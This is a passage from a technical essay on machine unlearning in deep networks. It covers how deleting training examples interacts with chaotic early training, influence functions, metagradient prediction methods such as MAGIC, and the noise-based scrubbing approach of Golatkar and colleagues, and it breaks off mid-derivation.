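Deleting $z$ therefore first displaces the weights a short distance along gradients of real examples, and the two runs then use identical batches until $z$ next comes up. Changing a batch also displaces the weights a short distance along such gradients, so it is a fair substitute for deletion. As more direct evidence, Jordan reports that changing only the first batch of data has a similar effect to changing one weight.

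The stand-in is less faithful in that it disturbs training only once, while deleting an image disturbs it in every epoch. In the main experiment of Kwok and colleagues, training lasts 25,000 steps with batches of 128. If it uses all 50,000 of CIFAR-10's training images, that is 64 epochs, so a deleted image would disturb the run 64 times. Repeated disturbance probably raises the barriers more. In their comparison, a single disturbance, scaled to the size of ordinary batch noise, gave lower barriers than different noise at every later step.

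An experimenter can choose when to disturb a network, but the random shuffle of the training data determines when a deleted example first affects it. In the first 125 steps, or 0.5% of training, the network sees 16,000 images, which is 32% of the training set. A forget set of ten random images therefore has about a 98% chance of including at least one of these. The remaining images have all affected the network by about step 390, when the first epoch ends.

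A deletion also changes the loss. Both copies in the experiment minimize the same loss on the same data, so any difference between them comes from instability alone. After a deletion, even perfectly stable training would end at slightly different weights, as it does for a convex model. And unless the trainer has a fixed rule for filling the deleted example's place in its batch, removing one example can push every later example into a different batch, which is a much bigger change than altering a single weight.

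### The first half percent of training

The main experiment uses ResNet-20, a 20-layer image network that reaches about 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10. At the start of training, a batch disturbance 0.01% as long as the initial weight vector led to a large barrier. That disturbance changes nearly every weight by a tiny amount. Kwok and colleagues then applied changes of the same relative size to fewer and fewer weights, and found that changing a single weight was enough. A change this small is well below the noise from nondeterministic hardware arithmetic, so two runs that differ only in rounding can end up in different basins.

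By 0.5% of the way through training, the same disturbances produced much lower barriers. The learning rate was still rising then, as it peaks 2% of the way through. Stability kept improving, and by the halfway point only disturbances of about 10% of the initial scale left any barrier.

Gaussian disturbances generally did less damage than batch disturbances of the same size, but at the start of training both led to high barriers. Kwok and colleagues conclude that the early instability comes mainly from the state of the network and hardly depends on the direction of the disturbance. Later in training the direction does matter, and batch disturbances, which resemble deletions, are more disruptive.

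Reordering the neurons did not lower the barriers. The matching algorithm isn't guaranteed to find the best order, so a better one may exist. But the same algorithm does lower barriers to some degree between networks with different starting weights, and networks that began as identical copies should be easier to match. The internal representations also differed more after earlier and larger disturbances. If unlearning leaves a network in the wrong basin, the network therefore seems to differ from the retrained model in how it works, not just in the order of its neurons.

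Training was more stable with a wider and shallower network or a warm-up ten times as long, and more stable still with both, but a disturbance at the start still left a barrier. Adam, an optimiser that scales each weight's step by its recent gradients, made training less stable than plain SGD did. The evidence on batch size and weight decay (a steady pull of the weights toward zero) is inconsistent. Kwok and colleagues report in their main text that larger batches improve stability and weight decay reduces it, but they report the opposite for both in their appendix.

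Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, independently found the same two phases using disturbances of size $10^{-7}$. For VGG-16, another image network, a substantial barrier appeared only if the disturbance came before about step 2,500. For ResNet-20 the change came somewhere between steps 100 and 500. They also found that in the stable phase the network keeps changing in ways that a linear approximation misses, though within a narrow range. Fort and colleagues had found that a linear approximation describes this phase well, which would help with unlearning because linear models are the ones with exact updates. But when Zhou and colleagues switched to training a linearised network partway through, test accuracy was generally better the later they switched.

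A disturbance after the short chaotic phase can still matter to someone who wants the retrained model's exact weights or predictions. Summers and Dinneen fixed all random choices for the first part of a 500-epoch run and let them vary afterwards. Even when the runs were identical for the first 50 epochs, their final accuracies varied nearly as much as if they had differed from the start, and the variation declined only gradually as the identical period grew longer. This is consistent with the barrier results, because two networks in the same basin can still give different predictions. Kwok and colleagues also found that networks with no barrier between them had somewhat different internal representations.

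The other finding comes from language models. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, trained a model with 77 million parameters for 5,000 steps and disturbed its weights at various points by a relative size of $10^{-5}$. After a disturbance at step 2,000, the two copies disagreed about the likeliest next word or word fragment in roughly 27% of cases 1,000 steps later. After one at step 4,000 they disagreed in at most 1.5%. With two other seeds the sensitive points they identified were at steps 1,500 and 3,500, although the response at step 3,500 was much weaker. So sensitivity can peak well into a run, and the timing depends on the seed. (5,000 steps is very short for a language model, so perhaps all of this still counts as early.)

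Liu and colleagues also perturbed Adam's running averages of past gradients but not the weights, and the copies diverged about as much. A method that resumes training from a checkpoint whose training included the forget set would have to correct those averages too.

### How fast the runs separate

The worst-case recursion for non-convex losses allows the gap between two runs to grow exponentially throughout training. Kwok and colleagues tracked the distance and the barrier during training, and neither grew exponentially. The distances Hardt and colleagues measured didn't either.

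An earlier paper seems to disagree. Herrmann, Granz and Landgraf (2022), in *Chaotic Dynamics are Intrinsic to Neural Network Training with SGD*, report that runs diverge exponentially at the beginning of training and more slowly later. Their evidence for the exponential part is a calculation. They take the matrix $I-\eta H_s$ by which each step $s$ multiplies a tiny gap, multiply these matrices together along an actual training run to get a matrix $Y_t$, and compute

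$$\lambda(t)=\frac{1}{t}\ln\|Y_t\|,$$

where $\|Y_t\|$ is the largest factor by which $Y_t$ can stretch a gap in any direction. This number, a Lyapunov exponent, is the average growth rate up to step $t$. It was positive early in training and then fell toward zero.

An average rate that falls toward zero is compatible with a short burst of growth. If gaps grow a thousandfold in the first 100 steps and then stop growing, the exponent is 0.069 at step 100 and only 0.0069 at step 1,000. It also describes infinitely small gaps in the direction that grows fastest. When Herrmann and colleagues measured the distance between real pairs of runs, starting from a disturbance of length 0.1, it fitted

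$$\sqrt{at^2+bt},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants. The $bt$ part is what a random walk would give, and the $at^2$ part is steady drift. In their main example the distance grew to about 1, which is roughly tenfold over the whole run.

The two papers therefore agree about measured distances and differ mostly in what they call exponential. Very small gaps probably do grow exponentially for a short time, until they are too large for the linear approximation to hold. One result from Kwok and colleagues fits this explanation well. Their curves were nearly the same for every size of disturbance, whereas in a linear system a disturbance ten times as large would stay ten times as large. Neither paper tests the explanation directly, and their set-ups also differ. Herrmann and colleagues used networks small enough to compute the full Hessian at every step, and disturbed them only at the start. Their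 results became erratic with disturbances smaller than 0.1, which they attributed to numerical error.

Their calculation shows that nearly all the growth came from directions in which the loss curves downward. Upward curvature greater than $2/\eta$ can also enlarge a gap, because each step then overshoots, but curvature that strong hardly ever occurred in their networks. Herrmann and colleagues tried to make training stable by not moving in the downward-curving directions, and the networks got stuck at much lower accuracy. When they introduced the restriction partway through training, learning slowed down from then on. At least in these small networks, training makes much of its progress in the same directions that make it unstable.

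Slow growth in the difference between runs later in training helps unlearning only a little. A run that falls on the wrong side of a ridge in the loss landscape even once can end up far from the retrained model, and the one-weight experiment suggests that this can happen within the first few hundred steps.

### Starting from a pre-trained network

Fine-tuning skips the chaotic start of training because it begins from pre-trained weights. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) found that fine-tuning runs from the same pre-trained model generally end in the same basin, even with different batches. Juneja and colleagues (2023) found language models for which these runs can end in different basins.

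Kwok and colleagues applied their single disturbance to both kinds of model. They pre-trained a 50-layer image network on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. When fine-tuning started from a late pre-training checkpoint, disturbances of up to 1% of the initial scale left a barrier of 0.00, even when applied at the beginning of fine-tuning. Pre-training on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 gave barriers of at most 0.01. A checkpoint from the first 0.24% of pre-training was much less stable, and the same network trained from random weights was less stable still.

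The copies had different weights even when the barrier between them was zero. In the runs from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, the size of the disturbance had almost no effect on the final distance between copies, which was 39.4 for a relative size of 0.00001 and 39.5 for one a hundred times larger. Certified methods need noise in proportion to the distance they can prove. If deletions behave like these disturbances, a run and its counterfactual with the same seed would end up about 39 apart in this setting however much the forget set mattered, and a method that compares the two runs step by step could never prove a smaller bound. Pre-training puts both runs in the same basin, where local information about slope and curvature is at least relevant, but reaching the counterfactual run's exact weights still requires retracing the run.

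More pre-training didn't always improve stability, either. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned MultiBERT, a set of reproductions of the language model BERT, on five language tasks, starting from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pre-training steps. On two of the tasks, QNLI and RTE, which test whether one text answers or follows from another, the last checkpoint gave the largest barriers. It also gave the best accuracy, reaching 91% on QNLI compared with 84% from the earliest checkpoint. They also fine-tuned OLMo-1B, an open language model, on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. Checkpoints from after 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens of pre-training text were again less stable than one from after 4 billion.

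They speculate that long pre-training overfits the model to its pre-training data and makes it brittle. An image model showed something similar, so the effect isn't limited to language models. When they fine-tuned two versions of an 86-million-parameter Vision Transformer on CIFAR-100, the version that had first received an additional round of training on ImageNet had barriers about ten times as high.

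Pre-training usually makes the outcome of fine-tuning much more predictable, but most of the exceptions are among the large language models that people most want to remove data from. The benefit also depends on whether the forget set was in the fine-tuning data, in which case deleting it leaves the pre-trained starting weights unchanged. Deleting examples from the pre-training data changes the chaotic phase of training.

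### Equal accuracy, different answers

One could object that this variation doesn't matter if every run produces an equally good model, since a company with the "wrong" one would be no worse off. Jordan gives the best evidence for this view. Across 60,000 runs of the same training procedure on CIFAR-10, test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points, and the best run scored 1.4 points higher than the worst. But these differences were almost entirely due to luck with the particular test images. When Jordan split the test set in half, the runs in the top quarter on one half averaged only 0.02 points higher than the remaining runs on the other half.

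If each network's errors on different images were independent, with each image having its own probability of error, the standard deviation of the networks' accuracy would be 0.145 points. The observed value is barely higher. The excess gives an estimate of how much the networks really differ in quality, a standard deviation of about 0.033 points in accuracy on new images of the same kind. For ImageNet the estimate is 0.034 points.

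The choice of seed sometimes matters. Fine-tuning BERT-Large to recognise paraphrases produced real differences in quality between runs, with a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, ten times the figure for the smaller BERT-Base. The ImageNet networks also differed more on sketches than on photographs like those they had trained on. But Jordan makes a convincing case that no seed is meaningfully better than another for ordinary training and test data, so someone who only wants an accurate classifier can ignore the differences between seeds.

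Networks with the same average accuracy can give different individual answers, though. Jordan shows a test image that 36% of the networks classified correctly, although all of them had about the same overall accuracy. Similarly, in Liu and colleagues' language model, the disturbance at step 2,000 changed 28 of the answers to 200 questions about everyday physical situations but left the accuracy at exactly 56.0%. This matters because unlearning concerns what a model reveals about particular examples, which can change a great deal while the average stays the same.

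Jordan's networks also all trained on the same data, so the experiment shows how much models vary with the seed, but not whether deleting an example changes that distribution. Suppose that 95% of networks trained with the mislabelled photograph of a cat classify it as a chair, and only 2% of networks trained without it do. The two groups would show no visible difference in average accuracy, because the photograph is only one of 50,000. But if the owner kept the original model and declared the photograph unlearned, anyone could test that claim by showing the model the photograph. With $\delta$ close to zero, the certificate would need an $\varepsilon$ of at least $\ln(0.95/0.02)\approx3.9$.

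The chaos may even help meet the distributional target. Jordan found that a network with one altered weight disagrees with the original about as much as a network trained from a new seed does. If deletion works the same way, it mainly replaces a single run's draw from the distribution with another, much as in the toy case with two equally likely outcomes. The random spread would then partly replace the noise that certified methods add. But it offers no protection against someone who has the retain set and knows the seed, since they can rerun the training and see that the weights don't match. It also doesn't hide effects that a deleted example has on nearly every run, such as the label "chair". Measuring this common effect for a given example requires training many networks with the example and many without it.

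## Leaving out one example and predicting the result

The most direct way to find out what one example did to a network is to retrain the network without that example. Black and Fredrikson did this in *Leave-one-out Unfairness* (2021) out of concern for fairness. If a bank's model refuses someone a loan, the refusal shouldn't depend on whether a stranger once applied there. They used five datasets: credit records, US census data, brain recordings, pictures of clothing and photographs of faces. For each, they trained a network, removed a randomly chosen training example, retrained from the same starting weights with deterministic arithmetic, and counted the predictions that changed. They did this for 100 examples per dataset, or 50 for the faces.

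Every removal changed the prediction for at least one other data point. One network used census data to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. Removing a 39-year-old man, a service worker with an 11th-grade education, changed 603 of its predictions, about 2% of the dataset. One was for a 51-year-old self-employed woman with a bachelor's degree. With the man in the data, the network was 87% confident that she earned more than $50,000, and without him it predicted that she did not.

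Black and Fredrikson's main measure is the share of predictions that change after at least one of the removals. This was about 7% for the credit records, 10% for the census data and 77% for the faces. The last figure is harder to interpret because the program kept drawing new random pairs of faces during training, so those runs differed in more than the missing photograph. The researchers saw similar behaviour on a smaller set of fixed pairs.

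For a strongly convex model, the effect of one example shrinks in proportion as the dataset grows. In deep networks, the share of predictions that changed differed by less than one percentage point between the clothing dataset, with 60,000 training images, and the credit dataset, with only 800 records. Leaving out one example changed far fewer predictions in linear models on every dataset except the faces, and most of those predictions had low confidence. In deep networks, many of the changed predictions had confidence above 90% on most of the datasets.

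Black and Fredrikson also trained networks with 100 different seeds on unchanged data and counted the changed predictions in the same way. New seeds changed more predictions than deletions did on the credit and clothing data, and fewer on the census data and brain recordings. Deleting one example, like changing a single weight, is therefore about as disruptive to a particular run as choosing a new seed. Some of the disruption may come from reshuffling, though, because removing an example can move the remaining ones into different batches even when the seed is fixed.

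### Separating a deletion from the noise of the seed

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, deleted an example by leaving it in its place and setting its weight in the loss to zero. They wanted to know whether the effect of a deletion stands out from the differences between seeds. For a training example $z$ and a test example $z'$, the effect is

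$$\tau(z,z') = \ell(z';\theta_{-z}) - \ell(z';\theta),$$

where $\theta_{-z}$ is a network trained without $z$. This is a random quantity, because both networks depend on their seeds. To estimate it, they trained ten networks with $z$ and ten without, and used the last five checkpoints of each. Doing this for every pair of examples required tiny datasets: 150 training images of handwritten digits in three classes, and 500 from CIFAR-10.

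They then tested each effect for statistical significance. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the deletion had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. A two-layer network's average p-value was 0.025 on the digits and 0.487 on CIFAR-10 when only the batches varied, and rose to 0.331 and 0.692 when the starting weights varied. A vision transformer averaged 0.786 on the digits even though only its batches varied.

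The test probably overstates significance because it compares each of the 50 checkpoints trained with $z$ to each of the 50 trained without it, then treats the 2,500 differences as independent. Its failure to find most effects is therefore more convincing, and its positive result on the digits is less convincing. Nguyen and colleagues did find some pairs of examples with a consistent effect across seeds, but such pairs were rare in most of their experiments.

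An effect may exist even if it is too small to detect. Suppose that the loss on a test image varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that deleting a training image raises the average loss by 0.01. For the difference to be twice its standard error, an experimenter would need about 800 networks trained with the image and 800 without. Halving the error requires four times as many models, according to the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022). But *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) reports that researchers often average over as few as five retrained networks for each subset of the data.

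Giving both runs of a pair the same seed can reduce the noise. *LoRIF* (2026) describes such an experiment on the language model GPT-2 small, in which 50 deletions and 50 seeds required 2,550 training runs. The two runs in each pair shared the same starting weights, data order and batches. But little of the noise cancels if one missing example separates the two runs as much as a new seed would.

Black and Fredrikson compared individual runs and found that deletions change them a great deal, while Nguyen and colleagues compared groups of runs and usually couldn't tell the groups apart. We would expect both results if a deletion mostly replaces one draw with another from nearly the same distribution.

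### The first-order effect of an example

Since retraining is so expensive, researchers have long tried to predict its result. The classic tool is the influence function, which already appeared as a relative of the Newton update. To derive it, let $J(\theta)$ be the average loss on $n$ training examples, and reduce the weight of example $z$ by $\epsilon$:

$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; J(\theta) - \epsilon\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

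At $\epsilon=0$ this is the trained model $\hat\theta$, and at $\epsilon=1/n$ the example is gone. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so $\nabla J(\theta(\epsilon)) = \epsilon\nabla\ell(z;\theta(\epsilon))$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $\epsilon$ at zero gives

$$H\,\theta'(0) = \nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta(1/n) \approx \hat\theta + \frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta),$$

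where $H$ is the Hessian of $J$. Multiplying the shift in the weights by the gradient of a test example's loss predicts how much that loss will change.

Here $H$ still includes the curvature of the deleted example. In the earlier example of a model that learns the mean of 2, 4, 6 and 8, deleting the 8 with the influence function moves the weight from 5 to 4.25, while retraining moves it to 4. The error shrinks quickly with more data because the formula divides by $n$, whereas the exact update divides by $n-1$.

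With a strongly convex loss, deleting one example out of many moves the minimum smoothly and only a short distance, so a straight-line approximation gives a good estimate of the new minimum. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) found that such predictions closely matched retraining for logistic regression with a penalty on large weights.

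### Predictions for deep networks

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested the formula on networks of increasing size. They began with a network small enough that they could compute its Hessian exactly, trained on measurements of iris flowers. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units reduced the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Predictions were also worse for deeper networks, whose loss curved more sharply at the trained weights.

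On larger networks, they selected the 40 training images with the largest predicted influence on a test image and deleted each in turn. The table gives the rank correlations for networks trained with weight decay.

| Network | MNIST, test image with highest loss | MNIST, test image with median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network (2,600 weights) | 0.87 | 0.82 | not tested | not tested |
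| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG-13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

Weight decay didn't help every network. For the CIFAR-10 test image with the highest loss, VGG-13 and ResNet-18 had better correlations without it.

These numbers come from an easier test than exact unlearning requires. Basu and colleagues started from the trained weights instead of retraining from scratch, and continued without the deleted image for 6% of the original number of steps, so the networks never repeated the chaotic start of training. They report that retraining from scratch gave similar correlations where they compared the two. For ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images they tried. Part of the problem was how they measured the effect of deletion. Two more epochs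 on the full data, with nothing deleted, lowered the loss on one of those test images by 0.679, so the effect of extra training could easily hide that of a missing image.

### The question that the formula answers

Bae and colleagues divided the mismatch between influence functions and retraining into five parts. Two are ordinary approximation errors, which they found to be small. One comes from replacing a curve with a straight line, and the other from solving for $H^{-1}\nabla\ell$ only approximately, because inverting the Hessian of a large network is impractical.

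Most of the mismatch came from the other three. The formula describes what happens near the trained weights, whereas retraining starts from the initial ones (the warm-start gap). The damping that makes the Hessian invertible acts like a penalty on moving away from the trained weights (the proximity gap). Training usually stops before the network reaches a minimum, so some of the change after a deletion comes from further training on the other examples (the non-convergence gap).

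A loss with two weights shows how serious the warm-start gap can be. Suppose one example has loss $\tfrac12(w_1-1)^2$ and another has loss $\tfrac12(w_2-1)^2$. Training on both from $(0,0)$ ends at $(1,1)$. Without the second example, the loss doesn't depend on $w_2$, so retraining from $(0,0)$ ends at $(1,0)$. Continuing from the trained weights leaves them at $(1,1)$ however long training runs, so $w_2$ still contains information about the deleted example. The influence function also predicts no change, because the deleted example's gradient is zero once the model fits it perfectly. Both losses are convex, so this failure doesn't require ridges or separate basins. It can happen whenever a model has enough weights to fit its training data exactly, as many deep networks do.

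With the three gaps taken into account, the influence function approximates the solution of another problem:

$$\min_\theta\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n D\big(f_\theta(x_i), f_{\hat\theta}(x_i)\big) - \frac1n\,\ell(z;\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\hat\theta\|^2.$$

Here $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the network's output on training input $x_i$, $D$ measures how far that output has moved from the trained network's output, and $\lambda$ is the damping constant. The solution raises the loss on $z$ while changing the other predictions and the weights as little as possible. Bae and colleagues call it the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF.

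They checked this by deleting 20 random examples, one at a time, from a tenth of MNIST. For a network with two hidden layers, the influence function's predictions had a correlation of $-0.55$ with the effects of retraining from scratch, 0.22 with the effects of retraining from the trained weights, and 0.98 with the PBRF. For ResNet-20 the three correlations were 0.09, 0.02 and 0.81. Twenty deletions are too few to estimate any single correlation precisely, but the PBRF gave by far the highest one for all five networks they tested. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts the same interpretation for much larger models.

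Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions aren't really fragile, because they accurately estimate the PBRF, even though people had meant to use them to predict the result of retraining. This is a reasonable defence when the goal is to find mislabelled examples, since a mislabelled photograph will stand out by either measure. It doesn't help much with unlearning. If the deleted photograph changed the network's predictions for a hundred similar ones, the PBRF holds those predictions near their current values, whereas retraining would let them change.

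### Following an example through training

An alternative is to differentiate the training path. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, first show that convexity matters less than people had thought. If the Hessian is invertible where training ended, a slightly altered loss has a stationary point nearby, and the influence function approximates it. But retraining may not end there. They therefore keep the initial parameters and batches fixed and calculate how changing an example's weight in the loss affects each training step.

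Let $D_t$ be the derivative of the weights at step $t$ with respect to reducing the weight of $z$, with $D_0=0$. For SGD their result amounts to

$$D_{t+1} = (I-\eta H_t)D_t + \frac{\eta}{b}\nabla\ell(z;\theta_t),$$

where the last term appears only if $z$ is in the batch. That term is the direct effect of the missing gradient. The factor $I-\eta H_t$, which also governed the gap between two runs, accounts for the way later steps shrink or enlarge earlier changes.

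Methods that only add up gradients leave this factor out. Schioppa and colleagues point out that TracIn, a popular way of scoring training examples, is one such method. *Unrolling SGD* (Thudi, Deza and colleagues, 2022) studies an unlearning method with the same omission. The method saves the weights from the start of training, computes the deleted example's gradient there, and adds it back to the final weights once for each time the example was used. This requires computing only one gradient. The paper also expands the whole training run in powers of the learning rate $\eta$ to analyse the remaining error. The leading error terms come from pairs of steps, because an earlier step changes the gradient computed at a later one. A run of $t$ steps has $t(t-1)/2$ such pairs, each multiplied by $\eta^2$ and a curvature, so doubling the length of training roughly quadruples the bound on the error.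 The paper suggests a change to the training loss meant to keep this error small.

Adding an example's gradients back can correct too much or too little. Over a long run, upward curvature can shrink the example's early contributions almost to nothing, so adding the whole gradient back creates an error almost as large as the original contribution. Downward curvature can enlarge them so much that adding the gradient back removes almost none of their effect. The correction therefore makes sense mainly for short fine-tuning runs with small steps, where the factor stays close to 1.

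Including the factor gives the correct derivative, but the derivative may be useful only for very small changes. Schioppa and colleagues prove an upper limit on how quickly two training paths diverge, and the divergence in their experiments was close to that limit. It grew faster than linearly with the number of steps. As a result, influence functions predicted the effect of a changed loss for a limited number of steps and then became less accurate, even with all random choices fixed. This happened with both BERT and ResNet models. In the ResNet, the most negative curvature was about $-5$, while the regularisation was about 0.0001, far too weak to make the loss convex.

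They suggest using influence functions over short stretches of training instead. To correct a wrong prediction, for instance, one can find the training examples that most influenced it and take a few fine-tuning steps on them. This can fix the prediction, but it doesn't produce the model that would have resulted from training without those examples.

### Differentiating through the whole run

Work from 2025 gives a more favourable picture. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, predict the effect of deletions on one particular run, with the starting weights and the order of the data fixed. For a given deletion, let $f$ be the loss that a retrained network has on some test example and $\hat f$ a method's prediction of it. Averaged over seeds, the squared error splits into two parts:

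$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f-f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f-\mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(f).$$

A perfect prediction is possible in principle if the seed is known and fixed, because the variance is then zero, but no method can remove the variance if the seed is unknown.

To make the prediction, they compute how the test loss responds to the weight of every training example. A gradient of this kind, taken through the whole training process, is called a metagradient. The forward calculation of $D_t$ would have to run once for each training example. MAGIC works backwards from the end of training instead. For SGD, it starts with $v_T$, the gradient of the test loss at the final weights, and computes

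$$v_t = (I-\eta H_t)\,v_{t+1}$$

for each earlier step. The vector $v_{t+1}$ describes how much a small change to the weights just after step $t$ would alter the final test loss. Each time the batch at step $t$ contains $z$, the predicted change in test loss from deleting $z$ grows by

$$\frac{\eta}{b}\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta_t)\cdot v_{t+1}.$$

A single backward pass gives this sum for every training example, and the prediction for a forget set is the total over its members. The calculation needs the weights from every training step, and storing them all would take an enormous amount of space. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) introduced REPLAY, an algorithm that stores the weights from only a few steps and recomputes the rest when needed. The number of steps stored grows logarithmically with the total number of steps. The paper used REPLAY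 on models with up to 2 billion parameters.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested the predictions by deleting many random subsets, retraining each time with the same random choices, and comparing predicted with actual losses. For ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images deleted, the average rank correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For the language model Gemma-2B, fine-tuned to follow instructions, the correlation was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than chance. The predicted losses were also about right in absolute terms. The predictions became less accurate as the deleted share grew toward 20%, as expected of a straight-line approximation.

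MAGIC's success in predicting the effect of deleting 1% of CIFAR-10, or 500 images, is strong evidence that some training procedures for deep networks respond smoothly to deletions. If small changes always altered training unpredictably, no first-order method could predict the result of deleting so many images. It is also strong evidence that much of the earlier failure came from poor approximations of the derivative.

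The predictions depend on a property that Engstrom and colleagues call metasmoothness, which means that doubling a small change in an example's weight should roughly double the effect on the result. Many standard training procedures don't have this property. Researchers can often find a variant that does, but it can take work. The ResNet-9 in these experiments pools its features with a smooth function, and the language models were trained with a version of Adam that has an extra constant inside a square root to keep the metagradients from growing too large. Two of the three test cases, Gemma-2B and GPT-2, were fine-tuning runs, which tend to be more stable.

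Ilyas and Engstrom mention a simpler workaround, which is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point. This is consistent with the finding that ResNet-20 leaves its chaotic phase after a few hundred steps. However, the calculation then excludes the data used in those steps. If an example from the forget set appears there, the calculation misses its effect through the new starting point, even though a deletion has the largest effect in that part of training.

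### From predicted outputs to retrained weights

Even a perfect prediction of the loss on one test example is only a single number. Each further test example requires another metagradient, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the network. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) presents a method meant to make this practical for many test examples by working with compressed versions of their metagradients. Knowing the outputs still wouldn't be enough to determine the weights, since different weights can produce the same function.

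The forward calculation could predict the retrained weights directly for a whole forget set at once, with the sum of the set's gradients in place of $\nabla\ell(z;\theta_t)$. But it would take longer than retraining with the same seed, because every step would need a Hessian-vector product, which takes more computation than an ordinary gradient. It would also only approximate these weights, the literal target of unlearning, while retraining gives them exactly.

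The backward calculation is more useful for someone who cares about a limited set of outputs. Once the metagradients are computed, predicting the effect of a new forget set takes only a sum. A company could predict how the retrained model would behave on chosen inputs, then fine-tune its current model to match. Georgiev and colleagues (2024) had already proposed this matching with older prediction methods, and Ilyas and Engstrom name near-perfect unlearning as a possible use of their own method. This would be approximate unlearning without a certificate. A correlation of 0.96 doesn't limit the worst error, and an attacker can choose inputs that the company didn't. The tests also deleted random examples, whereas a real request may cover all the photographs of one person, whose effects reinforce each other.

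### Changes in the distribution of runs

Meeting the weaker target, the same distribution over seeds, requires knowing how a deletion changes the whole distribution of models. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) predicts this change and identifies training examples that greatly change the distribution of some output without necessarily changing its average. For example, half of all runs might have a loss of 0 on a test image and the other half a loss of 2. If every run has a loss of 1 after a deletion, the average is the same but the distributions don't overlap. Comparing only averages would miss this change, no matter how many networks were trained.

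Mlodozeniec and colleagues also use this view to derive influence functions as a limit of differentiating through training, without assuming that the loss is convex. This gives the old formula a second justification, alongside the PBRF, but the justification applies to the collection of runs. It doesn't make the formula any better at predicting where one particular run would have ended.

*f-INE* (2025) reports that scores from influence functions, TracIn and the newer TRAK vary a great deal when only the order of the data changes. It redefines an example's influence as a hypothesis test between models trained with the example and models trained without it. This is closer to the definition of certified unlearning, whose inequalities with $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ limit how well any such test can do. A certificate has to cover every possible test on the weights, including those that no experimenter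 has thought to try.

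## Forgetting images with a pre-trained network and added noise

Golatkar and colleagues made the first attempt to unlearn from deep networks by relying on the stability of SGD. If training with and without the forget set ends at nearby weights, a small correction and random noise should make the two results impossible to tell apart. They call this scrubbing and tested it by removing photographs from image classifiers.

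Scrubbing is meant to protect against an attacker who has the network's weights and can examine them in any way, for example by measuring how confident the network is on certain images or how quickly it relearns them. The attacker doesn't know the seed and so can't work out where a particular run should have ended, which means scrubbing only has to match the distribution of retrained models. Differential privacy is stricter, because it protects even against someone with access to the entire training process.

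### Measuring what remains in the weights

Let $P$ be the distribution of a scrubbed model's weights over all seeds, and $Q$ the distribution for models that never saw the forget set. Golatkar and colleagues measure the difference between them by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim P}\left[\ln\frac{P(\theta)}{Q(\theta)}\right].$$

This measures how much evidence a scrubbed model provides, on average, that it was once trained on the forget set. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same. It is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits.

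No calculation on the weights can increase the divergence, so a small value protects against every possible test. Suppose an attacker has to guess whether a model is scrubbed or retrained, and both are equally likely. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, the guess is right with a probability of at most

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)/2}.$$

At 0.02 nats this limit is 55%, barely better than a coin toss. In certified unlearning terms, 0.02 nats corresponds to $\varepsilon=0$ and $\delta=0.1$. The limit rises to 85% at one nat, and from 2 nats upward the inequality gives no protection. Sharper inequalities exist, but at 10 nats they allow more than 99.99%.

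Too much noise ruins the network, so Golatkar and colleagues look for the scrubbing procedure that minimises the loss on the retain set plus $\lambda$ times the divergence. A larger $\lambda$ favours forgetting over accuracy. They also let $Q$ include noise added to the retrained models, because otherwise the noise alone would distinguish a scrubbed model from a retrained one.

### Comparing runs with the same seed

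For a deep network, $P$ and $Q$ have a vast number of dimensions and many separate peaks, so estimating the divergence directly is hopeless. Golatkar and colleagues instead prove an upper limit that compares runs with the same seed:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)\le\mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{KL}(P_s\,\|\,Q_s)\big].$$

Here $P_s$ and $Q_s$ are the distributions for a single seed $s$, so the only randomness left is the noise that scrubbing adds. This is called the local forgetting bound. It holds because an attacker who knows the seed can always ignore it, so knowing the seed never makes the two kinds of model harder to tell apart.

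With Gaussian noise the bound becomes simple. Let $\theta_s$ be the original weights, $\theta'_s$ the retrained weights for the same seed, and $h$ any fixed correction applied before the noise. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, then

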